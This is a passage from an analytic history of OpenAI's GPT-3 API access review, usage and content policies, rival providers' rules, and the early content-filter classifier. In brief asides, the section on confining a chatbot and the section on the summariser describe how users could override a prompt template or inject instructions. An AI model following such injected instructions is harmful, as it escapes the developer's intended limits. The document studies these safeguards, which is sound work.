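- measures against risk, such as rate limits, content filters, human review, monitoring and a notice that AI had written the text

Tingiris adds that the form included a question about growth plans. It also explained prices so that applicants could estimate the quota they needed. For $100 they could buy just under 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, or ten times as many from the smaller curie.

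The video was better evidence than a written answer. An applicant could claim in writing to have a filter, but the video had to show how the application responded to offensive input. The applicant chose that input, however, and could pick one that the application handled well. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) says that the company also "red-teamed" applications, meaning that it attacked them to find weaknesses.

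OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or "in some cases a turndown". In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer called jkane asked what reviewers looked for. A new OpenAI employee posting as rosiecam replied that the review was mainly for safety, that it didn't matter how original or compelling the product was, and that a high-level summary of the system was enough. OpenAI wanted to help people get approved, rosiecam wrote, and tried to explain refusals so that applicants could change their products to meet its policies.

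No approval or refusal rates are known. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and OpenAI said it reviewed all applications and approved only those that used the model responsibly. The platform also had tens of thousands of developers, but many of them may never have asked to launch anything, so these figures don't give an approval rate.

### Five questions

In September 2020 OpenAI listed the questions it asked in a review:

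1. Is this a currently supported use case?
2. How open-ended is the application?
3. How risky is the application?
4. How do you plan to address potential misuse?
5. Who are the end users of your application?

OpenAI singled out the second question, how open-ended an application is, as a key factor. It described an open-ended application as one that lets people easily generate large amounts of customisable text from arbitrary prompts. Such an application is close to being the API under another company's name. Approving it means approving whatever its users later think of, so a reviewer learns little from the form. If an application only sorts support tickets, however, the reviewer has a fairly good idea of everything it will produce.

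In March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, to read it all. It could review a few hundred applications by hand, but that only helped if it could infer something about the text from the application.

OpenAI suggested several ways to make an application safer: having a person check the output, restricting who could use the application, processing or filtering the text, limiting its length, monitoring use and confining the application to a topic. Shevlane explains how a developer could confine a chatbot to mathematics with the prompt alone. The developer's software puts each user's question at the end of a template containing three sample questions and answers. Two are about mathematics. The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election,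 and the answer is an apology explaining that the chatbot only answers questions about mathematics. Since GPT-3 continues patterns, it will probably turn down other off-topic questions too.

Shevlane calls this a hope, and it is a fairly fragile one, because the model treats the user's question as more text to continue, so a user can type something that sets up a different pattern. However, OpenAI could see the prompts and could in theory notice if a developer dropped the template after approval.

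### A summariser and a tweet generator

Two made-up applications illustrate how the questions worked in spring 2021. The first shortens customer complaints of up to 100 words to one sentence for the staff of an online shop. The second takes a topic and an opinion and writes 20 tweets.

| Question | Complaint summariser | Tweet generator |
|---|---|---|
| Supported use? | Sometimes, with short inputs and a content filter | No, since February 2021 at the latest |
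| Open-ended? | Little: the complaint determines the content | Very: any topic and any opinion |
| Risky? | A summary may leave out or distort a complaint | One person can appear to be many |
| Plan for misuse? | Input limit, filter, staff can check the original | Filter and daily limit, but users can post the tweets anywhere |
| End users? | Logged-in employees | Anyone who signs up |

The second question separates the two applications, because the shop's complaints largely determine what the summariser writes, while the tweet generator writes whatever its user wants people to believe. The fourth question also counts against the tweet generator, since its developer has no control over the tweets once someone has copied them. Length does not separate the applications, as both produce very short texts. Nor does a content filter, which might catch a racist tweet but not 20 polite tweets praising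 a fake cure, because they contain no offensive language.

The tweet generator's developer could have improved the answer to the last question by selling only to companies that had proved their identity. OpenAI would still have refused, because it had ruled out the whole category. Ruling out the category was simpler than judging each developer's customers, but it also excluded some harmless products.

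The summariser would also become riskier if its developer opened it to the public. A user could paste in an instruction or the beginning of a rant instead of a complaint, and the model might follow the instruction or continue the rant. A limit of 150 tokens, about 110 words, mainly stops people from entering long documents and leaves plenty of room for inputs like these.

### What developers complained about

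At least one team abandoned a product because of the length limits. In *What are you building with GPT-3?*, a developer describes a tool that wrote product descriptions in Polish and had impressed the people who tried it. It was about 80% finished when the developer read the safety guidelines more closely and found that its outputs were around four times too long. Descriptions within the limit were "very short and useless". The team considered changing the product but disliked depending so heavily on OpenAI, and gave up. The developer accepted some of the blame for not reading the rules earlier and called the restrictions understandable.

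OpenAI later came to doubt these limits. It had set maximum output lengths because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations. It then piloted longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. By March 2022 it thought that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. The pilot included few customers, and those OpenAI trusted enough to include were probably less likely than others to break the rules. Still, the finding suggests that OpenAI was right to worry about tweet generators and that the Polish team may have lost its product for little benefit.

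Other developers could not tell where the limits applied. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, the original poster asked whether the 150-token limit applied to everything a user entered or only to each API call, and gathered from the replies that splitting a 600-token text into four calls might be acceptable. In jkane's thread, another developer pointed out that users could get around the rule on summarisers by uploading a document to a question-answering tool and asking for a summary. This developer liked that OpenAI judged each case in context, but didn't know whether a grey area meant "likely to be approved" or "highly unlikely". In *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*, someone who wanted to summarise lectures and business meetings proposed a classifier to check that the input really was a transcript. This would address open-endedness directly, but lectures are far longer than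 150 tokens.

Developers also watched what their competitors were allowed to do. *How to get 600 characters limit like in copy.ai* complained that Copy.ai, a popular tool for writing marketing text, accepted 600 characters of input and did not seem to filter anything, and called this anti-competitive. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 600 characters is about 150 tokens, so Copy.ai may have been at the normal limit. The complaint about filtering was harder to dismiss. Someone from Copy.ai replied that the company was revising its trust and safety policies and was in contact with OpenAI about toxic content. The Polish tool's developer understood that established customers could ask for an exception allowing longer outputs in return for more detailed usage data.

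The angriest complaint, in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, came from a developer who wrote that new chatbot rules had prohibited an application halfway through its development, and that the changes seemed arbitrary. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI listed the risks of chatbots: false information in an emergency, discriminatory attitudes, distress to the user, incitement to violence and physical damage. It said that limiting chatbots to a clear purpose would reduce these risks.

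The developer was not satisfied, because a game character could hardly mislead anyone about a medical emergency and none of the listed risks explained the ban on "non-platonic" conversation. The developer concluded that OpenAI simply wanted to avoid bad publicity about creepy chatbots.

The point about games works well for false information but less well for distress, because a player can be hurt by what a character says. Another developer in the thread tested a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter and found that it repeatedly said it was not racist to use certain racist words. OpenAI said publicly that it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. That may well be true, but a company worried about its image would have written the same rule, so the rule doesn't show whether OpenAI was worried about publicity.

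### Access for researchers

Academics applied through a separate access programme. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI had admitted "a very limited number", giving priority to work on fairness and representation. OpenAI already had results from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. By 2022, researchers working on topics such as bias and misuse could apply for subsidised API credits.

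Researchers who got in could send prompts and study the completions, which was enough to measure how often GPT-3 wrote something biased. Without the weights, they could not look inside the model to find out why. They also needed OpenAI's permission, as the outside partners had with GPT-2. OpenAI was choosing the topics for research on its own product, which could leave gaps in other areas even if the work on its chosen topics was good.

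### The end of the waitlist

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI began letting developers in supported countries sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) said this was possible because of progress with its safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. Until October 2022, developers still needed approval before launching their applications.

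According to Towards AI's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 universally available to developers*, new users received $18 of credit, valid for three months, which bought about 300,000 tokens from the largest model. OpenAI still asked on the sign-up form what they wanted GPT-3 for. But they could now generate about 4,000 tweets before OpenAI had reviewed an application, so it was relying more on noticing misuse as it happened.

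Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reports that Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of products and partnerships, described the rate of misuse the company had identified so far as "really, really low". OpenAI had vetted everyone who got access during that period, so the rate was an uncertain guide to misuse after vetting ended. Welinder also argued for learning from experience, starting "when the stakes are low in some sense" and building up the tools and organisation OpenAI would need later.

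### The case for structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, made a general argument for releasing AI this way, through "structured access". The developer lets people use a system but prevents harmful uses, and keeps users from modifying or copying the system to get around the restrictions. GPT-3 was Shevlane's main early example. Similarly, laboratories that print DNA to order are supposed to screen the orders in case someone is making a weapon.

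A developer can restrict how people use a language model by changing the model or by setting rules for its use. To keep people from using it for medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model worse at harmless tasks. It could instead turn away customers who want to diagnose patients. OpenAI's review took this second approach. Rules are also easier to change than the model, so a developer can drop one that proves too strict or add one after an unexpected problem.

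Shevlane's main argument is that developers cannot get this kind of control by choosing what to publish, because anyone with enough information to use a model at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text, so it was unusable until users found a substitute for the code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Partly for the same reason, Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, since the smaller models were worse at everything, including writing fake news.

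OpenAI's reviewers had to tell harmful uses from harmless ones using a five-line description, a short video and a list of promised safeguards. These could expose a careless developer or a bad product idea, but they were much less useful against someone who lied on the form, so OpenAI also needed to monitor what customers did after approval.

### Private gatekeepers and open copies

The obvious objection to structured access is that it lets a private company decide what everyone else may build. OpenAI wrote the rules, decided whether an application met them and handled any objections itself. It also had a commercial interest in the results. In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, while developers without such a partnership were still on the waitlist.

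Shevlane takes the objection seriously and suggests putting such decisions under outside control. Governments could set standards for who gets which capabilities, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who gets access. Researchers could send developers tools for examining a model's inner workings, and the developers would run the tools on their own servers and return the results. These proposals would answer much of the objection, but no comparable outside authority oversaw OpenAI's review in 2020 and 2021.

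Shevlane also disputes that publishing a model spreads power evenly. Publication lets everyone use the model but gives nobody a say in how others use it, so a community that wants common rules may find it harder to enforce them. Some tools also mostly help people who already have power. An employee who downloads workplace surveillance software, for example, can't realistically install it on the boss's computer. This is a good reply to the claim that open release is automatically democratic, but it is less relevant to the Polish copywriting tool, whose developers only wanted to write longer product descriptions.

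Open models gave such developers an alternative. The research group EleutherAI published the weights of GPT-J in June 2021. With six billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, GPT-J could not fully replace it, but anyone could run it without filing an application or tracking token use, including people OpenAI had refused for good reason. OpenAI's review could therefore prevent only misuse that required a model better or cheaper than the open ones.

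By 2022 there was an open model of GPT-3's size. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* reports that the company Eteria was offering BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, at $0.04 per 1,000 tokens, while OpenAI was charging $0.06 for its largest model. OpenAI then cut its price to $0.02. Few people could run a model that large on their own machines, so most BLOOM users would still have needed a host, which could set its own rules and, like Eteria, keep a waiting list.

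OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). By then, the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead with models whose weights anyone could download.

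## What customers were forbidden to do

When OpenAI launched its API in June 2020, it said it would cut off customers who used it for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), which it called "obviously harmful" uses. By the end of 2021, OpenAI had detailed rules on applications and a separate list of nine kinds of forbidden text.

### From four harms to nine categories

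The Q&A below the launch announcement added intentional deception to the four banned uses and banned any use that harmed people physically, emotionally or psychologically. By September 2020 the ban covered uses that caused such harm as well as those meant to cause it. OpenAI did not define its terms, so "radicalization" might have meant recruiting for a terrorist group or writing angry opinion columns.

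OpenAI's use-case guidelines were more specific, ruling out open-ended chatbots as well as tweet and Instagram generators. The answer to *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, was that the risks of such chatbots were too high because people might become attached to them, misuse them or ask them for medical or legal advice.

OpenAI wrote its early rules for risks that it and outside researchers expected. Its staff later gave two examples, misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes computer code. Customers also did things that no one had ranked as a top risk, such as acting out racist fantasies. In March 2022, OpenAI acknowledged that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. One practical reason to lengthen the lists of forbidden uses is that closing a customer's account is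 awkward when no rule mentions what the customer did.

On 15 November 2021, three days before it ended the waitlist, OpenAI added a section on content to its guidelines. It had nine categories:

| Category | Forbidden text |
|---|---|
| Hate | Expresses or encourages hatred of people for their identity |
| Harassment | Is intended to threaten, bully or harass someone |
| Violence | Glorifies violence or celebrates suffering |
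| Self-harm | Encourages or depicts suicide, cutting or eating disorders |
| Adult | Aims to arouse or promotes sexual services; sex education and wellness are exempt |
| Political | Tries to influence the political process or serves a campaign |
| Spam | Goes out in bulk to people who did not ask for it |
| Deception | Misleads, as in fraud or disinformation |
| Malware | Is code meant to do harm, such as ransomware or a virus |

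Some of these definitions were much broader than others. OpenAI forbade glorifying violence, which still allowed a battle scene in a novel. But it forbade any text that "depicts" self-harm, which, taken literally, included a novel about anorexia.

OpenAI prohibited customers from "knowingly" generating such text or letting others do so. A customer therefore didn't break the rule if the model wrote a slur that nobody had asked for, as a base model easily could. The timing also made sense because, once anyone could sign up and start experimenting, all users were producing text but many had no application for OpenAI to review.

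### Rules about products and rules about text

A use rule restricts the kind of application a customer may build, while a content rule restricts the text that anyone may produce with the application. OpenAI would have refused a bakery's tool for writing daily tweets about its bread because it was a tweet generator, even though the tweets fall into none of the nine categories. OpenAI allowed e-mail assistants, so if someone used one to write a threat to a former partner, only the content rule would cover the threat.

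OpenAI could apply rules about use before launch without reading any output, but it had to inspect the generated text to apply rules about content. Because GPT-3 was generating billions of words a day, software had to do most of the inspection.

Several of the nine categories are hard to enforce by reading the text alone. An advertisement for running shoes is ordinary marketing on the shop's website but spam when someone emails it to a million strangers. A message asking a friend for €200 because the sender has lost a wallet is deceptive only if the wallet is not lost. OpenAI could not see who received a message or whether it was true, so it could do more about spam and deception by refusing risky products and looking for unusual volumes than by reading individual texts.

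### Why OpenAI banned each kind of text

OpenAI's reasons for banning the nine categories clearly differed, though it did not sort the categories by reason. Some of the text would help people commit crimes, most plainly ransomware and fraud, and many threats are also illegal. Even when a use is already illegal, a ban in the contract lets the company close an account without waiting for a court.

Much of the rest was harmful but legal, at least in some of the countries where OpenAI had customers. American law, for example, protects most hate speech and most writing that glorifies violence. The political category went furthest beyond the law, since democracies depend on campaigning. It banned a volunteer's leaflet for a council candidate along with foreign influence operations. The ban covered ordinary campaigning because OpenAI had studied influence operations more closely than other kinds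 of misuse, and a reviewer can't tell from a leaflet who is behind it.

OpenAI had a different reason for banning adult content: its filters could not sort good uses from bad. It said it was working on the filters and intended to allow acceptable uses in some of the banned categories as they improved. Adult content was its only example of this problem, though political content would also fit the description. A ban like this is provisional because it depends on how good the filters are, not on a judgement that the content is always harmful.

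### Adult content from 2021 to 2026

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, described the origin of the company's ban on erotic uses in a New York Times essay (also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*). In spring 2021 the team discovered that players of one customer's text-based role-playing game, a description that fits AI Dungeon, were using it for sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd", and sometimes the model had introduced the sexual content. OpenAI adopted the ban after months of debate about users' freedom.

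Adler writes that the problem was the intensity of users' emotional attachment to chatbots, rather than erotica itself, because it could make volatile sexual exchanges dangerous for people with mental-health problems. OpenAI had no tools to manage that safely. The company gave a slightly different reason in November 2021. A better filter might separate a consensual scene from an abusive one, but it could not detect from a single passage whether the reader was becoming dependent on the chatbot.

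Adler wrote four years later, in an essay criticising OpenAI's new plans. But the forum answer about open-ended chatbots also mentioned attachment, so the worry was probably not hindsight. This is some evidence against one developer's suspicion that OpenAI banned "non-platonic" chatbots only because it cared about bad publicity.

By March 2022, OpenAI had built its own classifiers for erotic content and several other banned categories. It reported in a footnote that erotic output correlated with misuse. Even a harmless erotic story could therefore be a useful warning sign to staff monitoring accounts, though the correlation is a better reason to review the account than to ban the story.

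On 14 October 2025, while OpenAI was under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on users, Sam Altman announced that the chatbot would soon write erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Altman said the company had "mitigated" the mental-health problems, but Adler replied that it had offered little evidence. OpenAI had just published figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among ChatGPT users, but no earlier ones for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether things had improved.

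OpenAI's new usage policy, which took effect on 29 October, had no general ban on adult content, but it still forbade sexual violence, intimate content made without a person's consent, sexual material involving minors, and exposing minors to sexual content. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's restrictions because it first wanted to get better at predicting which users were under 18. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the "adult mode" would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*.

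After two delays, OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT in March, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The AFP story *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that some employees doubted the product fitted OpenAI's mission and that investors thought the commercial benefit might not justify the risk to its reputation. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding.

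Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT still restricted erotica and that the adult-content option still had no launch date. The usage policy in force since 20 November 2026 has no general ban on erotica, so OpenAI's product is stricter than its written rules.

In 2021 OpenAI presented the ban as a problem of classifying texts. By 2026 it was trying to tell adults from minors, and it did not know how such conversations would affect the adults. Better filters could not solve either problem. The investors' objections, five years after the suspicious developer's, also suggest that the developer was at least partly right about reputation.

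### Fixed rules at AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs advertised its service in August 2021 as more open than OpenAI's. Anyone could sign up and immediately try Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. The company limited misuse in the open beta by capping the amount of text each user could generate. Only developers who wanted to serve large numbers of people needed approval. They had to apply for a custom model, a private version adapted to their needs, and AI21 Labs reviewed every application by hand.

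Under AI21 Labs' *Usage Guidelines*, developers could launch without any additional approval if they followed fixed rules. These were in place by August 2024, when nearly the same text stood in AI21 Labs' *Responsible use*, and they may be a good deal older, since for evidence of bias they refer readers to the technical paper on Jurassic-1. Besides a short list of banned activities, the main rules were:

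- An application must not automatically post generated text to a public site where more than 100 people may see it.
- The first person to see the text must not be led to believe that a human wrote it.
- An application with more than 100 users a month must let them report harmful text, and the developer must monitor the reports and respond.
- Each prompt must contain at least 60 characters, or about ten words, that the developer wrote. The 2024 version exempts custom models.
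- Customers must not use the models to profile people by protected characteristics such as religion or ethnic background, or for automated decisions that substantially harm people on those grounds.

A developer could check most of these rules in an afternoon, without waiting for a reviewer or interpreting ambiguous wording. The 60-character rule was a mechanical way to limit how open-ended an application could be, which OpenAI considered the most important question. It required every prompt to include the developer's own instructions, so nobody could simply resell the bare model.

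But ten words do not constrain a model much. The instruction "Continue the following text in the same style as the author:" is exactly 60 characters long, and an application that puts it before whatever the user types is about as open-ended as OpenAI's Playground. AI21 Labs would also have had trouble checking compliance from a single prompt, because a prompt arrives as one piece of text with no label for the part the user wrote. It could have looked for a passage repeated across many prompts from the same account.

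AI21 Labs meant its rule on posting for bots. For example, it allowed a Twitter bot only if a person checked each tweet before posting. It would therefore have permitted the kind of tweet generator that OpenAI refused, as long as users posted the tweets themselves. A human check is a good protection against a model unexpectedly writing something vile, but not against a propagandist, who would approve the tweets. AI21 Labs also banned misinformation, but without a review before launch, it could find violations only afterward.

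AI21 Labs' disclosure rule also applied only to the first reader. A marketing writer had to know that a machine had produced the copy, but could then present it as their own. This limit was realistic, since AI21 Labs could not track a text after someone copied it.

### Cohere's longer list

An early version of Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* required every developer to describe a use case and get it approved, much as OpenAI did. Cohere also expected developers to understand the models' limitations and recommended that they read a survey of language-model research. It asked them to document their application's potential harms and to link users to the model card, which describes the model.

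Its list of disallowed uses was longer and more specific than OpenAI's nine categories. It included spear phishing, academic cheating, manipulating search engines, and "catfishing" (luring someone with a false identity). One rule forbade a single person to use generated text under many seemingly independent identities, which describes astroturfing more exactly than OpenAI's one-word ban did. Another rule, which could apply to a fair amount of ordinary public relations, forbade sharing positive generated text to draw attention away from harmful actions.

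| | OpenAI, late 2021 | AI21 Labs, by 2024 | Cohere, early version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Required | Not required | Required |
| Social media | No tweet or Instagram generators | A person must check posts that over 100 people may see | No automated posting |
| Disclosure | Users must know the text is not human-written | The first reader must know | Applications must disclose it |
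| Political persuasion | Banned | No specific rule | Banned |
| Sexual content | Banned, with an exception for education | Only child pornography named | No distribution of explicit acts |

Cohere was also stricter about unintentional harm. OpenAI prohibited "knowingly" generating hateful text, while Cohere banned perpetuating racism or sexism "even if unintentional". The same Cohere document warned that language models might encode stereotypes common on the internet, which made it hard for developers to be sure they were complying. Cohere also reserved the right to end access, at its sole discretion, for harms not on the list, so developers could not tell from the rules alone exactly which uses might lose them access.

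Cohere's rules on testing, however, were more permissive than many later policies. Developers could deliberately attack the model to find its weaknesses if they reported any harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the results. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, prohibits "unsolicited safety testing".

### Joint best practices in June 2022

On 2 June 2022, the three companies published a joint statement, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It was addressed to any organisation that develops or deploys language models, including those that publish their models' weights. One part covers misuse and another covers unintentional harm, a division close to the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

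"Best Practices for Deploying Language Models", published by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs in June 2022, recommended that developers publish guidelines forbidding material harm through means such as spam, fraud and astroturfing. The guidelines should also say which fields need extra scrutiny and ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Developers should build systems to enforce these rules, which could include rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring for unusual activity.

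For unintentional harm, the advice was to evaluate models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training text, train on human feedback, and document remaining weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code. The final recommendations were for companies to consult widely, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat workers decently. For instance, people who label model outputs should be able to opt out of tasks such as reading violent or sexual text all day.

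The statement was not binding. It described itself as a preliminary recommendation that was expected to change significantly, and it contained no deadlines, outside checks or penalties. The wording "may include" left each company free to choose its controls, so OpenAI was still following the statement when, in October of that year, it stopped making developers wait for approval.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two research centres gave supportive quotes, but none promised in them to follow the practices. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford centre for research on such models, praised the three sellers that wrote the practices for taking a first step, but said that more people from universities, industry and civil society needed a say. He added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. The sellers were writing a standard for their own industry, but it did say that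 a developer should enforce its rules as well as publish them.

### What later policies share

Two years later, such policies were common. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers of open-weight models increasingly used licences with a standardised set of restrictions, but policies varied widely across the industry. A company that builds on several models may therefore have to follow several different sets of rules.

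In February 2023, OpenAI combined its use rules and content rules into one policy, with more guidance on industries it considered high-risk. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes a reorganisation in January 2024 into three lists of prohibitions, one universal and the others for particular services. For example, people who built custom versions of ChatGPT could not aim them at children under 13. In October 2025, OpenAI returned to one set of rules for all products.

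That policy kept much of the 2021 list in some form, including the bans on harassment, spam, fraud, malicious cyber activity and political campaigning. OpenAI dropped the general ban on adult content and the separate category for hateful text, although the policy still forbids hate-based violence. It also forbids promoting or facilitating self-harm but no longer mentions depicting it, so the novelist writing about anorexia probably complies.

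The additions mostly concern what people do with a model's answers. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes decisions about housing, employment or credit without human review, and Cohere's *Usage Policy* has a similar rule on automated decisions about individuals. Both effectively restrict use rather than content. A content filter would not block a sentence rejecting a loan application, for example, because the sentence contains nothing offensive.

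Klyman also found that developers use these policies to keep competitors from using their models. OpenAI's policy of November 2026 is unusually detailed on this point. It forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes for those models, including by having the models grade or select the training data. OpenAI argues that training on outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business.

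There is much less information about how companies apply their rules. In March 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Two and a half years later, Klyman still found that companies disclosed little. Without such figures, outsiders can compare the rules but not how often a company acts on them, so a company with a long list it doesn't enforce could look more responsible than one that enforces a short list. Klyman also warned that strict enforcement can shut out researchers and prevent beneficial uses, so more account closures would not necessarily be a good sign.

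Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their acceptable-use policies. Developers must include the policies in the technical documentation that regulators can request (Annex XI) and in the information they give companies that build on the model (Annex XII). Freely licensed open models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Neither annex specifies what a policy must forbid or requires developers to report how often they enforce it.

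The Act's separate bans on certain uses of AI probably influenced companies' policies more. OpenAI's 2025 policy forbids social scoring, predicting crimes solely from a person's traits, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. All three closely match practices the Act prohibits.

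## Automatic content filters

OpenAI's reviewers looked at an application before launch, but they could not read all the text it generated afterwards. To screen that text, OpenAI offered a content filter, a classifier that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The Playground showed a warning when the filter labelled a completion unsafe, but developers had to write their own code to call the filter and act on its labels in their products.

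### One token and a threshold

The filter was itself a language model, which developers called through the API like any other. Tingiris tests it with the harmless sentence "Are you religious?" The developer's software puts the sentence into a fixed template, after a marker that separates documents and before a line with two hyphens and then the word "Label:". The model then adds exactly one token, which should be 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe.

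The software also requests the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, as in the third-party code shown in Socket's *Comparing version 0.0.7 to 0.0.8*. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely token. OpenAI's published code set a threshold of -0.355 for label 2, so a 2 counted only if the model gave it a probability of at least about 70%.

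A developer called robgon-art (2021), in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, posted a copy of the code, which follows these steps:

1. If the model returns 0 or 1, use that label.
2. If it returns 2 with a log-probability of -0.355 or higher, label the text 2.
3. If it returns 2 with a lower log-probability, use whichever of 0 and 1 is more likely. If only one of them is among the ten likeliest tokens, use that one. If neither is, keep the 2.
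4. If it returns anything else, label the text 2.

According to a comment in the code, the threshold separates 2s that are "likely real" from false positives to discard. OpenAI evidently knew that the model returned too many 2s.

The third step could label a text safe even when the model gave that label a low probability. Suppose the model gives a text a 65% chance of being unsafe, 20% of being safe and 15% of being sensitive. It returns 2 (unsafe), but 65% is below the threshold, so the code picks the likelier of the other two labels and calls the text safe, even though the model put 80% of the probability on "sensitive" or "unsafe". A developer who wanted to treat such texts more carefully had to check the probabilities as well as the label.

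### A list of animals

In the forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, a developer called Osho had asked GPT-3 for names of animals. The model wrote a list including bees, ducks, pigs and a cockroach, followed by an off-topic remark about Japanese nouns. The filter returned 2 with a log-probability of -0.35437253.

That is a probability of about 70.16%, just above the threshold of about 70.12%, so under the published code the label of 2 stood and the list of animals counted as unsafe. Nobody in the thread explained why the model gave it that label. One possible reason is that people use many of these words, such as pig, cow and cockroach, as insults.

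Osho's first answer came from Joey, who also answered questions on OpenAI's behalf in *How does the content filter work?*, and it was wrong. Joey wrote that the text was "good to go" because the log-probability was just greater than -0.355. In fact, a log-probability above that threshold means the model is more confident that the text is unsafe. Another user converted the threshold to 70% and pointed out the mistake.

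The mistake was easy to make with negative numbers, and the instructions were ambiguous. OpenAI told developers to "accept" a 2 only if its log-probability was greater than -0.355, meaning that they should accept the label. Osho asked whether "accept" referred to the label or the text, because the two readings would have led to opposite decisions.

### Show, regenerate or block

Developers could show users any text with a final label of 0 or 1. OpenAI's documentation generally recommended not showing text labeled 2. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Joey suggested generating a new completion, or showing the original if the filter's confidence in the 2 was below the threshold.

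Generating another completion after the filter flagged one often made sense, because GPT-3's output is normally partly random and the same prompt can produce different text. But it used more of the developer's tokens and made the user wait. It also did little good when the prompt itself was the problem, since a second continuation of a racist rant would probably be racist too. In that case, the developer had to block the output and show an error message or prepared text.

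Label 1 confused people, including a developer who asked in *Content-Filter JS code* whether to carry on as normal after a 1 or handle it separately, and got no answer in the thread. Other developers had already made different choices. One program posted there returned yes or no and counted both 0 and 1 as acceptable, while the example in the code that Socket shows counts only 0 as safe. The same completion could therefore appear in one application but not another.

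OpenAI's documentation gave the code only in Python, so developers who used JavaScript translated it themselves. One translation in the thread was meant to replace a low-confidence 2 with whichever of 0 and 1 was more likely, but it chose 1 whenever 1 was among the ten most likely tokens. It also returned 404 as the label when the request to the filter failed, so an application that blocked only texts labelled 2 would have shown the text unchecked. A reviewer watching a two-minute video of the application would probably not have noticed either problem.

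The filter could also defeat a product's purpose. The developer in *AI Against Humanity* was building a website where GPT-3 filled in the blanks of a deliberately offensive card game. The filter gave a 2 to a joke about an actress's cocaine use and another about sex at a job interview. The developer concluded that both "would have to be blocked" and asked whether users could switch the filter off.

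A reply, apparently from OpenAI, said approval was unlikely unless the game was quite restricted. It said that slapstick violence was probably fine but slurs were not, and that cards the developer generated in advance and checked by hand would be easier to approve. It also suggested writing a content policy for the game and sending in about 100 sample cards that complied with it. The developer decided to build a crossword solver instead.

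The jokes were as crude as the developer intended, so the filter had not really made a mistake. But OpenAI wanted to distinguish slapstick from slurs, and a single "unsafe" label could not separate them, so people had to look at the cards.

### Harmless words in the wrong language

The filter also flagged plainly harmless text. The developer in *Other languages and unsafe completions* tried GPT-3 in Romanian, where "cum" means "how", and the filter labeled the result unsafe. Any Romanian text that asks how to do something is likely to contain the word, so regenerating the completion probably would not have helped much.

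A classifier that processes whole passages should in principle handle this better than a list of banned words, because the surrounding Romanian makes the meaning obvious, but only if it was trained on enough Romanian. Joey answered that the API worked best in English and that users could report misclassified text in the Playground.

OpenAI had also designed the filter to "err on the side of caution", as Joey put it in both threads, by flagging some harmless text rather than letting harmful text through. This is reasonable for a children's homework helper but makes less sense for a tool whose only user is a novelist. Both developers got the same model and the same recommended threshold.

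Steven Adler, OpenAI's former product safety lead, called the filter "really, really inaccurate" in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Adler said it was the best OpenAI had but far from good enough. Adler experimented with the filter and found that resetting its thresholds made the API more usable for customers and improved compliance with OpenAI's policies.

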